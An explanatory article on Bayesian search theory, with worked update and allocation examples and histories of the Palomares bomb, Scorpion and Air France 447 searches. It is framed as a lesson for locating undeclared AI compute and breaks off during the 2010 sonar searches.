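# Bayesian search for lost objects: the Scorpion, Air France 447 and MH370 searches, and what they teach about looking for undeclared AI compute

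## How an unsuccessful search changes a probability map

Bayesian search theory is a branch of applied mathematics for finding things whose location is unknown, such as sunken ships, crashed aircraft or people adrift at sea. A planner divides the search area into smaller places, estimates the probability that the object is in each one, and revises those probabilities as searchers report what they find. Analysts working for the US Navy laid the theory's foundations during the Second World War, and the US Coast Guard uses it to plan rescues today. The theory is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In a long search, nearly all of that evidence comes from looking in places and not finding the object.

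Searchers can easily make too much of an unsuccessful search. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Two ships spent 31 days listening for pulses from the beacons on its flight recorders and heard none. Almost two years later, a different search found the wreck on the seabed. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014), written by the analysts whom the French accident investigators brought in to work out where to look next, reports that the listening ships had thoroughly covered that area. The beacons had most likely failed. Anyone who had ruled out the area in 2009 would have had no reason to go back.

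### The update rule

Before a search, the prior map gives the probability that the object is in each possible place. The detection probability is the chance that the search finds the object if it is in the place searched. A search that does not find the object is called a null result, and updating the prior map to account for it gives the posterior map.

The rule that Stone and colleagues used for this step has two parts. Multiply the probability of each place by one minus the detection probability there, then divide every product by their total, so that the map sums to 1 again:

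new w(n) = (1 − d(n)) × w(n) / Σ (1 − d(m)) × w(m)

Here w(n) is the probability that the object is in place n, d(n) is the detection probability in place n, and the sum runs over every place m on the map. A failed search in one place makes every other place more likely, because d is zero where nobody searched, so the multiplication changes nothing there and the division raises the probability.

For example, a map might have three cells, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A ship searches A and finds nothing.

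| Cell | Prior map | Posterior map if detection probability in A was 0.9 | Posterior map if it was 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

With a detection probability of 0.9, the products are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2. They total 0.55, and dividing by that gives the middle column of results. With 0.5, they are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.75. The ship's search is the same in both cases, but the detection probability the analyst assumes for its sensor determines where to look next. Cell A becomes the least probable cell at 0.9 but is still a close second to B at 0.5. Below 0.4, it would remain the most probable cell despite the failed search.

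The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), an introduction for rescue planners, leaves out the division. In its example, an area has a 60% chance of containing the object, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the object if it is there, which leaves 15%. The division raises this to 27%. Both figures are correct. The 15% is the chance, judged before the search, that the object is in the area and the search misses it, while the 27% is the chance that the object is in the area after the search has failed.

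The undivided products have a use of their own. In the first version of the three-cell example they total 0.55, so 0.45 has gone from the map, and 0.45 was the chance that the search would succeed. Averaged over the prior map in this way, the chance that all the searching so far would have found the object is the search effectiveness probability, or SEP. (The Coast Guard's term is cumulative probability of success.)

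### How much credit a sensor deserves

Detection probability depends on the object (its size, colour and reflectivity), the sensor and the search conditions, according to Frost and Stone's *Review of Search Theory* (2001). Ideally somebody has tested that sensor on that kind of object in that kind of sea, but often nobody has. In *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* (2003), Cooper, Frost and Robe found that planners of land rescues asked searchers how many clues they would have found if there had been ten in the area. An answer of five became a detection probability of 50%. Cooper, Frost and Robe thought this method hopeless because searchers can reliably report only what they did find.

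Stone and colleagues write that detection probabilities taken from manufacturers and operators are usually too optimistic, so they allowed no sensor more than 0.9. The update depends on the chance of a miss, which is ten times as high at 0.9 as at 0.99. In the three-cell map, an unsuccessful search of A would leave it with 1% of the probability at 0.99 and 9% at 0.9.

If two searches of one area have detection probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the Coast Guard multiplies the chances of missing, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, to get a combined detection probability of 0.88. That is correct only if the misses are independent. Suppose instead that a sensor finds the object nine times in ten when it works, but has a one in ten chance of a fault that makes it useless on every pass. A single pass then has a detection probability of 0.81. Two independent passes would both miss with probability 0.04, but two passes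 with this sensor miss with probability 0.11, and a hundred passes would still miss with probability 0.1. This is a shared failure, in which one cause makes several searches miss together. Past a certain point, repeating the same search adds almost no information. Search theorists have long known of the general problem. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986), a short survey of the field, mentions work from 1972 that treats a sensor's power as uncertain.

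### Probability outside the map

A place that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however many searches fail elsewhere, because the rule only multiplies existing probabilities. The Air France analysts openly accepted this. Investigators had estimated that the aircraft could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles beyond its last reported position, so Stone and colleagues put the wreck inside a circle of that radius "with probability 1". The wreck was later found there.

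The rule does not reveal when the map is wrong, though. If searchers cover all three cells, A, B and C, each with a detection probability of 0.9, the products are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing by their total returns the map to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its values before the search. The map does not show that the SEP has reached 90% and that the object probably should have been found by now.

One remedy is to reserve some probability at the start, say 10%, for the possibility that the object is somewhere the analysis has overlooked. The three cells then scale down to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. After an unsuccessful search of A with a 0.9 chance of detection, A's value falls to 0.045, the others stay the same, and the total is 0.595. Dividing by that total raises the probability outside the map from 10% to about 17%. Unsuccessful searches of B and then C, also at 0.9, raise it to 28% and then 53%, at which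 point the object is more likely to be outside the search area than in it.

Cooper and colleagues criticize a computer program for land rescue that worked this way, with an extra segment named "rest of the world". They thought the segment had no clear meaning, since it could stand for the ground just past the search boundary or for the chance that the missing hiker is at a friend's house and not lost. The program also gave it no detection probability, although police inquiries or a radio appeal may well find a person outside the search area. A group in Alberta recommended a starting value of 20% because old records showed that one subject in five turned up outside the initial search area. Cooper and colleagues distrusted this value because they thought the records suggested that planners were drawing the area badly. They preferred to track the SEP and, when it climbs without a find, to review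 all the evidence and redraw the map.

For a wreck on the seabed the second complaint loses most of its force, since nobody is going to come across it by telephone. The starting value is the real trouble. If q is the probability outside the map at the start, and SEP is averaged over the mapped cells alone, then after a null result the probability outside is

q / (1 − (1 − q) × SEP)

With an SEP of 90%, an unsuccessful search raises a starting probability of 1% that the object is outside the map to 9%, 10% to 53%, and 20% to 71%. The formula cannot determine which starting value is right, but the two camps disagree less than they seem to, because anyone who knows the SEP can work out the probability outside the map from whatever starting value seems reasonable. The Coast Guard does not use the extra segment but draws the same practical lesson, that a high SEP and no find may mean the searchers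 are looking in the wrong place. If the object may not exist, as with a data centre that a government is suspected of building in secret, some probability should similarly be set aside for the possibility that there is nothing to find.

### Where to search next

With the posterior map in hand, the planner has to decide how to spend the next stretch of ship time. Let p(j) be the current probability of cell j, and let b(j, z) be the chance of finding the object with z hours of searching in cell j, if it is there. With T hours available, the best plan is the set of hours z(j) that

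maximises Σ p(j) × b(j, z(j)), subject to Σ z(j) ≤ T.

The sum is simply the chance that the planned search succeeds. If it fails, the planner updates the map, and the cycle begins again.

Frost and Stone trace this problem to a research group that the US Navy formed in 1942 to deal with German submarines in the Atlantic. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician at Columbia University, joined the group in 1943 and found the first solutions. His report, *Search and Screening*, was classified when it came out in 1946, but the part on distributing effort later appeared in an open journal as Koopman (1957). For the detection function b he used 1 − exp(−Kz), where K measures how fast the searcher covers ground. This curve flattens as effort increases. If one unit of effort in a cell gives a detection probability of 63%, a second unit raises it to 86% and a third to 95%.

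Because of that flattening, the best plan usually spreads its effort, though not evenly. Suppose that A, B and C are the same size and equally easy to search, and that there is one unit of effort to spend, enough for a 63% chance of finding the object in a single cell if it is there. Putting all of it into A gives a 32% chance of success, and splitting it equally among the three gives 28%. The best split is 0.76 to A, 0.24 to B and none to C, which gives 33%. The gain over searching only A is small because there is so little effort to divide. After a null result, A and B each have a probability of 0.35 and C has 0.30, and the next unit of effort should again go partly to A. Frost and Stone show the same effect for a smooth, bell-shaped map: an optimal search that fails flattens the peak into a plateau, and further effort makes the plateau lower and wider. Richardson notes that optimal plans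 typically search the high-probability areas repeatedly. It can therefore be optimal to search an area again even when nobody suspects that the first search went wrong.

Koopman's solution assumes that the object stays put and does not react to the searchers. Frost and Stone treat the search for something that is hiding as a separate, two-sided problem, which theorists study using game theory.

### Where the first map comes from

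A Bayesian search starts from a prior map, which analysts have to construct for each lost aircraft. As Stone and colleagues remark, nobody can crash the same airliner a thousand times in the same storm and record where it lands, so a probability defined as a long-run frequency has no meaning here. The map instead shows subjective probabilities, meaning how likely the analysts think each place is, given what they know. Some of the inputs are ordinary data, such as currents, winds and the record of earlier accidents, but the analysts must judge how much weight each one deserves. The detection probabilities are partly judgement too. In the lecture *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft*, Stone (2017) defends relying on such judgements on the practical ground that, in most searches, somebody has to choose where to send the ships before better data are available.

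Analysts organize their judgement by sorting the evidence into scenarios. Each scenario is a self-consistent account of how the object was lost, with its own location map and a weight for its credibility. The prior map is the weighted average of the scenario maps. Contradictory pieces of evidence can then both count, in different scenarios, and critics can see which weight to dispute.

The resulting map rarely fits a simple formula, so a computer stores it as a set of weighted sample points. For Air France 447, Stone and colleagues drew 75,000 positions at random from the prior map and gave each a weight of 1/75,000. The points were denser where the prior was higher, and averaged about four per square kilometre over the circle's 17,240 square kilometres. After each null result, the program calculated the chance that the search would have found a wreck at each point, then applied the update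 rule with n running over points instead of cells. The new weights served as the prior map for the next null result.

Adding up the weights of the points inside each grid square gives a readable map. The weights are calculated without the grid, so the method works even when search tracks cross the grid at odd angles. It also works for drifting objects. Each point becomes a path through time, and the program checks whether a search aircraft passed near that path at the right hour. However, the method represents only the places where points fell. If an analyst's assumptions put no points in some stretch of sea, that stretch has a probability of zero, and failed searches elsewhere will never raise it.

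## 1966–1971: the Palomares bomb and the submarine Scorpion

### A hydrogen bomb off the Spanish coast

On 17 January 1966 a disabled American bomber dropped its hydrogen bombs near Palomares, on Spain's Mediterranean coast, and one of them fell into the sea. Analysts in the US Navy's search for it introduced the search effectiveness probability (SEP) to track the search's progress.

One of the ships was Mizar, a converted cargo vessel that the Naval Research Laboratory had fitted out to tow cameras and other instruments just above the seabed. Brundage, a member of its search team, describes the search in *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search ERA* (1988). The Navy assigned Mizar an area near where a Spanish fisherman had reported that the bomb fell. The ship covered it and found nothing. It was about halfway through a second area when Alvin, a small crewed submersible, located the bomb a short distance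 to the southeast.

As far as the record shows, the bomb lay outside the areas that Mizar had covered, so the ship's instruments had not missed it. The fisherman's report brought the searchers close, but the search boxes drawn around the position he gave were slightly off. On a probability map, null results like Mizar's shift probability to the surrounding water, which is where the bomb was.

Such bookkeeping was new. The submarine Thresher sank in 8,400 feet of water in April 1963. The naval officer Frank Andrews describes the response as an ad hoc operation in *April 10, 1963* (Andrews 2013, first published in 1964). Thirteen ships went out, but the Navy had no search organization, technique or operating procedures for finding an object on the bottom at that depth.

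After Alvin found the bomb, nobody knew exactly where it was, because Alvin carried no transponder that Mizar's tracking system could use. A second submersible had to meet Alvin on the seabed and wait beside the bomb while Mizar fixed its position. The first attempt to raise the bomb failed when the lifting line snarled around an anchor, which cut it, and the bomb was lost again. This time the search area was very small. Alvin found the bomb again, with Mizar tracking it, and the Navy raised it from 2,850 feet on 8 April.

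### The loss of Scorpion

Scorpion was a nuclear-powered attack submarine with 99 men aboard. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, it left the Mediterranean around midnight on 16 May 1968, and Vice Admiral Arnold Schade, the commander of the Atlantic submarine fleet, then diverted it towards a group of Soviet ships southwest of the Canary Islands. On the evening of 21 May, its radioman reported that it was 250 miles southwest of the Azores and expected to reach Norfolk, Virginia, at 1 p.m. on 27 May. Nobody heard from the crew again. Schade organized a secret search on 24 May, three days before the Navy declared the submarine missing. By then, families had gathered on the pier in Norfolk.

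Scorpion's last message came more than five days before its expected arrival, so the wreck could have been almost anywhere along the route home. Sound recordings removed most of that uncertainty. The Navy kept hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed to listen for Soviet submarines. Those hydrophones and some civilian ones had picked up an explosion on 22 May, followed by crushing sounds much like those recorded when Thresher broke up. The sequence lasted a little over three minutes.

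A sound reaches hydrophones in different places at different times. Each difference in arrival time confines the source to a curve on the chart, and the source should be where the curves cross. The Navy combined the recordings with Scorpion's presumed track and speed and marked an area of "special interest" about 400 miles southwest of the Azores. In his account of the operation, Stone gives the final search area as 12 by 10 nautical miles.

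### Nine scenarios and one map

Even with a good acoustic fix, the wreck's position was uncertain because it depended on the submarine's course, speed and depth when the trouble started, and on how the hull flooded, none of which were known. Scenarios are a way to represent this kind of uncertainty. Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, report that the prior map combined nine scenarios, each with a credibility weight. Others had postulated both the scenarios and the weights.

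Richardson and Stone turned these judgements into a map by Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates probabilities by generating many random cases. In this type of simulation, each run picks a scenario with a chance equal to its weight, draws values for whatever the scenario leaves open, such as heading or speed, and calculates where the hull would land. After many runs, the share of landings in each grid cell is that cell's prior probability.

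A map that combines several scenarios can look unlike the map for any one of them. Suppose there are only two scenarios, one in which the submarine was still heading west towards home and one in which it had turned back east. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | West cell | Middle cell | East cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario "heading home" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Scenario "turned back" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
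| Prior map with weights of 50% and 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Prior map with weights of 70% and 30% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

When the two scenarios are weighted equally, the middle cell has the highest probability because it is the only one plausible under both, although it is not the most likely cell under either. A modest change in the weights is enough to move the peak west.

Unsuccessful searches also change the weights. If a ship searches the west cell with a detection probability of 0.9, the chance of finding nothing is 46% under the "heading home" scenario and 100% under "turned back". When the ship finds nothing, Bayes' rule therefore lowers the weight of "heading home" from 50% to about 32%. In this way, a failed search can give evidence about how a submarine sank.

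When other people set the weights, the analysts cannot tune them to get a map they like. But the map can then be no better than those people's judgements, and in 1968 there was no standard way to collect them. In 1986, Richardson surveyed the field and found that search theory still lacked systematic methods for building a prior map from subjective and sometimes conflicting opinions.

Finding the wreck did not settle which account was right. According to the Naval Institute article, experts who had seen photographs of the hull still defended at least three explanations. A technical group under John Craven, a Navy scientist, argued that a torpedo had started running inside the submarine and exploded. Schade suspected flooding through the trash-disposal unit, and a later panel favoured an explosion in the main battery. The official court of inquiry never determined a cause. Not knowing the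 cause was less of a problem for the search, because quite different accidents can leave a hull in nearly the same place.

### Keeping score at sea

Mizar sailed from Norfolk on 2 June. The scientific party normally included one operations analyst from Wagner Associates, a consulting firm, and Richardson and Stone describe analysis both on the ship and back in the United States. The analysts kept updating each cell's local effectiveness probability (LEP), the chance that all the searching so far would have found the wreck if it were in that cell. Each new pass over a cell raises its LEP, because the chances of a miss multiply if the passes have no shared cause of failure.

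Write p(j) for the prior probability of cell j, as it stood before any searching. Then

SEP = Σ p(j) × LEP(j)

and the posterior map follows directly:

posterior probability of cell j = p(j) × (1 − LEP(j)) / (1 − SEP)

This is the ordinary update rule in a form that is practical aboard a ship. The analyst needs only the original map and one running number for each cell, and can rebuild the current map from them at any time without repeating every earlier update.

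Suppose three cells, A, B and C, have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and several weeks of unsuccessful searching have brought their LEPs to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The SEP is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.57. The posterior probabilities are 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42, so C has gone from the least likely cell to the most likely.

The SEP has to use the prior probabilities. Averaging the same LEPs over the posterior map gives 0.40, which understates what the search has achieved because the posterior map has already shifted weight away from the well-searched cells. The calculation would count the failed search twice.

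Richardson and Stone used SEP as the overall measure of the operation and tracked it over successive periods. Unlike distance covered, SEP depends on where the ship searched. Mizar covered about 10,000 miles, 2,600 of them at a search speed of about one knot, but those totals would be the same whether it had searched likely or unlikely cells. A day spent in a cell with a tiny prior probability hardly raises SEP.

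### Why it took until late October

Scorpion lay within 260 yards of the grid cell with the highest prior probability, but Mizar did not find it until 28 October, 148 days after leaving port.

Part of the explanation is that each photograph covered little of the seabed. Mizar towed its instruments in an aluminium frame, which the crew called the fish, about 30 feet above the bottom. From that height each photograph showed a circle 100 feet across. At one knot, the cameras could cover about one-sixtieth of a square nautical mile per hour, so the final search area of 120 square nautical miles would have taken some 300 days of continuous towing with no overlap. By the end the cameras had taken about 143,000 photographs covering 12 square miles, roughly a tenth of the area.

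The fish also carried a magnetometer, to detect large pieces of steel, and a side-looking sonar, which sends out sound sideways and records the echoes. Both reach further than a camera, but a photograph is needed to show what they have found. The sonar was also still unproven. Brundage writes that it first gave a definitive clue in a deep search in 1969, when Mizar's team looked for Alvin, which had sunk the previous October.

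That search gives an idea of what 260 yards means at such depths. The team found Alvin after four days, took photographs, and left. Somebody had removed the navigation markers from the seabed, so when the ship returned to raise the submersible, finding it again took another four days, even though the equipment was working close to its best and the approximate position was known. Alvin was a much smaller target than Scorpion, though, so the comparison is loose.

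The search also took longer because the team on Mizar set aside a good early clue. The ship's camera had photographed a bent piece of sheet metal on the seabed. The magnetometer gave a signal like that of a man-made object in the same area, but the team attributed it to a magnetic outcrop of rock. They recorded no further magnetic anomalies and could not positively identify the metal as Scorpion's, so they searched elsewhere. After months without a find, they returned to the area near the metal. Within a few days the magnetometer registered the right kind of signal, the sonar showed an object standing clear of the bottom, and the developed film showed a large section of hull.

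Brundage thought the metal "was not accorded the high value it deserved" and that "five months were wasted". His figure can only be approximately right, since the whole search up to the discovery lasted a little under five months. It implies that the photograph dates from the first weeks of the search, probably from June. If Mizar had taken it in late September, the team would have lost about five weeks.

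Brundage blames a weakness in how the analysts valued clues found during the search. The update rule for null results does not apply to a contact. The analyst has to estimate how likely such a photograph would be if the wreck were nearby, and how likely it would be if the wreck were elsewhere and the metal were ordinary ships' rubbish. The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much the probability map should change.

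Suppose the ground around the metal held 5% of the probability, and a wreck there had a 20% chance of producing a photograph like this one. If stray rubbish had only a 1% chance of producing one, the ratio is 20, and the probability rises from 5% to 51%. If rubbish had a 10% chance, the ratio is 2, and the probability rises only to about 10%. These figures are made up, but they show how much depended on the amount of scrap metal on that part of the Atlantic floor, which few people could have known in 1968.

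Still, the analysts did not need to be sure about the metal to justify going back. The eventual return took a few days, and going back early could have saved about four months. If a return takes four days and success would save 120, it is worth making when the probability of success is above about one in thirty. Even the sceptical version of the calculation gives a probability well above that. Brundage's criticism seems fair on the facts he gives, though he has the benefit of hindsight. There may also have been other odd contacts above the same threshold, and chasing them all could have lost time too.

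The team may also have trusted their null result too much. The hull was near the metal, so the absence of more magnetic signals on the first visit was weaker evidence than it appeared. A search can find nothing even at exactly the right spot. In 1964 Mizar guided the crewed submersible Trieste down to the wreck of Thresher. Chester Buchanan, who led the laboratory's team, recalls that Trieste's crew reported seeing nothing. The team on Mizar averaged more and more position data and kept getting the same answer, until they began to doubt it. Then the observer in Trieste mentioned that he could not see the seabed either. Trieste was sitting on top of the submarine, with its viewport looking out over the edge.

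### Who found Scorpion

The people who interpreted the sound recordings, those who made the probability map, and Mizar's team all have a claim to the discovery. Frank Andrews, who also wrote about Thresher, offers a useful way to compare them. His *Operational problems in deep ocean search* (1971) describes the problem of search time as one of making the search area smaller and the sensor's sweep wider. He considered the other main difficulty, underwater navigation, to be in hand, thanks to pioneering work by Buchanan, Fred Spiess and others.

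The recordings did the most to narrow the search area. Gordon Hamilton, an acoustics specialist, usually gets the credit because he had set up Columbia University's listening station in the Canary Islands. Two searches that Mizar made in 1970 for lost French submarines show how much such information helps. The ship and instruments were the same, and the main difference was how well the team knew where to look. For Eurydice, they had an area of a few square miles. They began on 12 April and photographed debris on 26 April, even though steep, rocky ground made their sonar useless. For its sister ship Minerve, they had too little information to confine the search to a small area. They spent 16 days on smoother seabed, covered 13 square miles by sonar and one by camera, and found nothing.

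Even a small search area required a good ship. In 1963 seven research vessels worked in a box of 10 by 10 nautical miles around the place where Thresher sank. They found some debris, but Buchanan remembered the summer as one of failures caused by inadequate ships and equipment. Mizar arrived in June 1964 and took two days to locate and photograph the hull. The comparison somewhat overstates Mizar's advantage, because its team could build on the previous summer's finds.

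It is harder to tell how much the map contributed. The map was accurate. If the top cell had been one nautical mile square, a wreck placed at random in the final search area would have had only about a 1.3% chance of falling in that cell or within 260 yards of it. But this is one search, and people retell it partly because the map did so well. It is also unclear whether the map led to the discovery. Richardson and Stone say that the updated map was the basis for recommending where to search next, but in the laboratory's account, the bent metal brought Mizar back to the right place in October. The map and the metal pointed to the same area, and a search that had given proper weight to both would presumably have stayed there in June.

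Much of the popular credit has gone to Craven, and some of those who were at sea resent it. In the book *Blind Man's Bluff*, Craven claims to have told the searchers in October exactly where the wreck was. A man who served on the Navy survey ship Bowditch from June to August 1968 scoffs at this in *Commentaries, Reminiscences and Sea Stories*, a collection of memories from the survey ships. By October, he writes, Mizar had already towed its camera through the area and assembled the mosaic of photographs. He also repeats an admiral's remark that the Bowditch's people had found the submarine a day sooner than predicted.

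His memory conflicts with the laboratory's record, which has the first photograph of the hull on 28 October and the mosaic after that. The Navy's announcement also supports a late date. A caption from 31 October 1968, reproduced by the Naval Historical Center, dates the find to the day before. He may well be right that Mizar had been through the area earlier, because the bent metal shows that it had. The Naval Institute article further complicates Craven's part, because it dates his group's finding that Scorpion had been heading east, away from home, to November, after the discovery. Richardson and Stone do not name who supplied the nine scenarios, so we cannot tell from their summary how much of the map was his.

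The discovery also depended on the winch lasting long enough. On the run after the hull appeared on film, the winch's main drive coupling failed and the fish plunged to the bottom. The crew spent four and a half hours hauling it up with a small auxiliary motor, but the cable parted as the fish broke the surface. They had a spare fish and took another 10,000 photographs, but the search would have lasted longer if the coupling had failed one run earlier.

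### From one-off analysis to standard software

Within a few years, analysts were using search theory in very different settings. Richardson mentions its use in clearing unexploded ordnance from the Suez Canal in 1974. The best-known commercial case is the SS Central America, which sank off South Carolina in 1857 while carrying passengers and gold to New York. A private company hired Stone in 1985 to make a probability map for the wreck. He simulated a map for each scenario and combined the maps, much as for Scorpion. The company found the wreck in 1988 and recovered a ton of gold bars and coins.

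Rescue at sea is harder in that the target moves and its condition may be unknown. Richardson explains that a survivor may still be on the damaged vessel, in a life raft, or in the water with only a life jacket. These cases differ in how the target drifts, how easy it is to spot, and how long the survivor can live. Planners can treat them much like scenarios, but the best place to search changes by the hour.

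In 2007 the US Coast Guard put these methods into a program called SAROPS, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System, which it now uses routinely to look for people and boats. Stone says its users need not be experts in Bayesian search. His team also used it for Air France 447, to work out what the failure to find floating debris in the first days implied about where the aircraft had hit the water.

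## 2009–2010: the unsuccessful searches for Air France 447

### The last known position and the 40-mile circle

Air France 447 disappeared more than 500 nautical miles from the nearest coast, beyond radar coverage and where radio contact was difficult. The only evidence of its position came from the messages it sent automatically by satellite. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, reported its position about every ten minutes and sent maintenance messages in between. It sent its last position report at 02:10:34 UTC on 1 June 2009 and its last maintenance message at 02:14:26.

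France's Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), which investigated the crash, inferred its time from the lack of further messages from the aircraft. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2019) puts the end of the flight between 02:14:26 and 02:15:14, because the aircraft should have sent another message within a minute and did not. But a gap in messages can mean either that an aircraft has nothing to send or that it can no longer send anything (BEA, 2016), and an aircraft with a broken satellite link might have flown on.

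The circle around the last known position had a radius of about 40 nautical miles, the distance the aircraft would cover in five minutes at its cruising speed of Mach 0.82 (BEA, *Sea Search Operations*, 2012). That radius is an upper limit, reached only if the aircraft flew straight ahead at full speed until it hit the water.

### Nearly six days without debris

French and Brazilian aircraft began searching around the last known position on 1 June. Visibility was about 8 nautical miles, falling to 3 in squalls, and the next day it dropped to 2. On 2 June Brazil's defence minister announced that searchers had spotted wreckage, including a seat and traces of fuel. Ships recovered the objects, but none came from the aircraft. A helicopter picked up more unrelated debris on 4 June, and the Brazilian authorities then decided to announce only finds they had identified. A French radar plane logged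 hundreds of echoes from the sea surface, but its crew could not tell wreckage from breaking waves or whales unless a ship or another aircraft went to look.

On the morning of 6 June, a Brazilian corvette recovered a blue aircraft seat, two bodies and a suitcase containing an Air France boarding card. The first finds were 38 nautical miles north of the last known position. Searchers eventually listed over a thousand items and recovered about fifty bodies.

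By then the debris had been drifting for more than five days, and no aircraft had dropped buoys designed to measure the surface currents. Three sonar buoys, meant for other purposes, gave an idea of how much the currents varied. One drifted east-north-east at 0.6 knots on 4 June, and another drifted west-north-west at 1 knot on 15 June. Several weather and naval services ran the drift backwards to estimate the crash site. Their estimates differed by about 100 kilometres, more than the 74-kilometre radius of the 40-mile circle, so they did not help narrow the search.

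### Thirty-one days of listening

The locator beacons on the two flight recorders were built to emit a 37.5 kHz pulse every second. They were required to last at least 30 days, and the manufacturer expected about 40. According to Hydro International's *Air France Flight AF 447*, the first plan was for the French nuclear submarine Emeraude to find the pulses and for the research ship Pourquoi Pas? to then survey the site with sonar.

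A beacon's range is 2,000 to 3,000 metres, and the sea there averages about 3,000 metres deep, so searchers could not listen from the surface. The BEA chartered two tugs, Fairmount Expedition and Fairmount Glacier, to tow US Navy hydrophones about 1,000 metres above the seabed, along lines roughly 2,600 metres apart. Operators listened for the pulse and watched a display, but the system did not record the raw sound. Emeraude could search an area faster, but it could not dive deep, and nobody had tested its sonar on a beacon before it sailed.

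The BEA drew a search zone of about 29,000 square kilometres, larger than the 40-mile circle because it allowed for early drift estimates and for the possibility that the crew had tried to turn back. Between 10 June and 10 July the searchers covered about 22,000 square kilometres and found nothing. On 22 and 23 June, Fairmount Glacier towed its hydrophone past the wreck twice. The BEA later calculated that the hydrophone had come within about 2,350 metres of the cockpit voice recorder's beacon on the first pass and 2,000 metres on the second, and had stayed within 2,500 metres for half an hour each time.

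To plan the next search, the BEA then rated the reliability of this null result in each grid square on a three-level scale, based on the equipment used, the depth of the water and experience during the search. It gave a very good rating to every square the towed hydrophones had covered, including the one that contained the wreck. But the ratings did not account for the possibility that the impact had silenced both beacons. A year later, analysts who allowed for broken beacons put the detection probability at 0.77.

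### The sonar search of August 2009

Once the beacons' batteries had presumably run out, only sonar could find the wreck. From 27 July to 17 August, the Pourquoi Pas? towed a side-scan sonar at about two knots along lines 1,200 metres apart. It covered 1,230 square kilometres in a single row of grid squares south of the last known position. A remotely operated vehicle checked some of the echoes, and none of them was the aircraft.

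The BEA chose this row because the ships had run out of time to listen there and because its flat areas and gentle slopes suited a towed sonar. The ship also investigated a patch of pollution that a radar satellite had imaged on 2 June. The expedition found no wreckage, but it completed a depth map of the whole circle, which the BEA considered crucial to the later searches.

### The drift group's rectangle

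Before sending another expedition, the BEA set up a group of oceanographers to improve the drift calculations and identify a smaller area to search. The group first reconstructed the currents of early June 2009. It collected the tracks of 17 fishing buoys and two scientific drifters, short surface drifts by research floats, and satellite measurements of the wind. It used these data to estimate the currents, both by interpolating between the buoys and by running numerical models of the ocean, some of them adjusted to match the buoys.

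The group then simulated the drift of six objects backwards to the time of the crash: two sightings from 5 June, the galley and the first bodies from 6 June, and two more bodies from 7 June. For each version of the currents, it averaged the six end points to estimate the crash site. It used seven of its roughly fifteen versions, preferring those that best reproduced the buoys' movements. Stone and colleagues write that it also removed trajectories it considered outliers. The group gave each remaining estimate a bell-shaped (normal) error, then calculated the weighted mean of the estimates and its error. It drew a rectangle around that mean that should have contained the wreck with a probability of 95%. The rectangle lay north and west of the last known position and covered about 3,000 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the circle.

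That size implies great precision, because a rectangle of 3,000 square kilometres can hold 95% of a bell-shaped distribution only if the standard deviation is about 12 kilometres in each direction. Yet a later presentation led by the group's own lead scientist, *Search of the AF447 wreckage area* (Ollitrault, Bentamy and colleagues), put the interpolation method's error at about 25 kilometres after five days, and the models' error at 35 to 100 kilometres.

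The group's estimates were not independent. They used the same six objects, and the same buoys had either supplied the data or helped decide which versions to keep. Averaging four independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 25 kilometres, would reduce the standard deviation to 12.5, but averaging does not remove an error that all the estimates share. If the real standard deviation was still 25 kilometres in each direction, a square of the same area would have had about a 53% chance of containing the wreck. At 35 kilometres, the chance would have been 32%.

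The buoys were also too far away to help with the start of the drift, since on 1 and 2 June all of them were at least 100 kilometres from the last known position. Ollitrault and colleagues thought the reconstructed path was probably realistic back to 3 June, but the currents in the first 46 hours were largely unknown. At a typical speed of 0.3 metres per second, debris could have travelled 50 kilometres in that time. They therefore drew a circle of that radius around the estimated position on 3 June and labelled it a zone that "could have been proposed, but was not". The circle has more than twice the area of the rectangle.

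In a simple model of wind-driven currents, several flows fitted the buoy data, and some of them placed the crash near the last known position. In June 2010 the French Navy dropped nine proper drift buoys in the area, eight of which worked. With these on a 50-kilometre grid, the interpolation method reproduced their drift to within about 10 kilometres after five days. The lack of nearby current data in 2009 therefore seems the best-supported explanation for why the wreck was outside the rectangle.

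Discarding trajectories probably mattered less. Keeping them would have widened the zone, perhaps enough to include the wreck, but would have given little reason to start near it. The group made a more serious mistake by relying on drift alone. In nine earlier accidents in which airliners went out of control at cruising altitude, every aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. Combining that record with the drift estimates would have moved probability towards the centre of the circle. Stone and colleagues claim that failing to use a Bayesian approach in planning the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. That is plausible, but a Bayesian map that gave full weight to the failed beacon search would also have led the ships away from the centre.

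The group also considered the patch of pollution in the satellite image. It covered about half a square kilometre, and the group calculated that leftover kerosene from the aircraft could have formed a film that size, one micrometre thick, 30 hours after the crash. Under two versions of the currents, the patch would have started near the last known position. However, the group could not find currents that explained both the patch and the debris found days later. The BEA eventually concluded that the patch had nothing to do with the aircraft, so its apparent origin roughly where the wreck lay was a coincidence.

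### The sonar searches of April and May 2010

For the 2010 search the BEA chartered two ships. Anne Candies towed a US Navy sonar called Orion over the flatter ground to the east. Seabed Worker carried three Remus 6000s, uncrewed submersibles operated by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. They followed programmed tracks about 60 metres above the rougher seabed to the west. Between 2 and 25 April the two ships searched around 4,500 square kilometres, about one and a half times the area of the rectangle, and did not find the aircraft.

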